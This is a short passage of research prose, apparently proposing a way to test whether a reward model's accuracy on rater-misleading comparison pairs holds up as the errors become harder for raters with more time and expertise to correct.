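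Researchers could test whether the results carry over to judgements beyond human ability by repeating the second step with raters who have more time and expertise. Some pairs would mislead raters who have three minutes but not raters who have a day. Others would still mislead specialists after a week, and these come closest to questions that nobody can judge. If the reward model's accuracy stayed close to what its network could achieve, even on the errors that are hardest to correct, a developer would have some reason to expect the same beyond human ability. If accuracy fell steadily as the errors became harder to correct, good results on well-known misconceptions would be a poor guide to how the model handles questions that nobody can judge.
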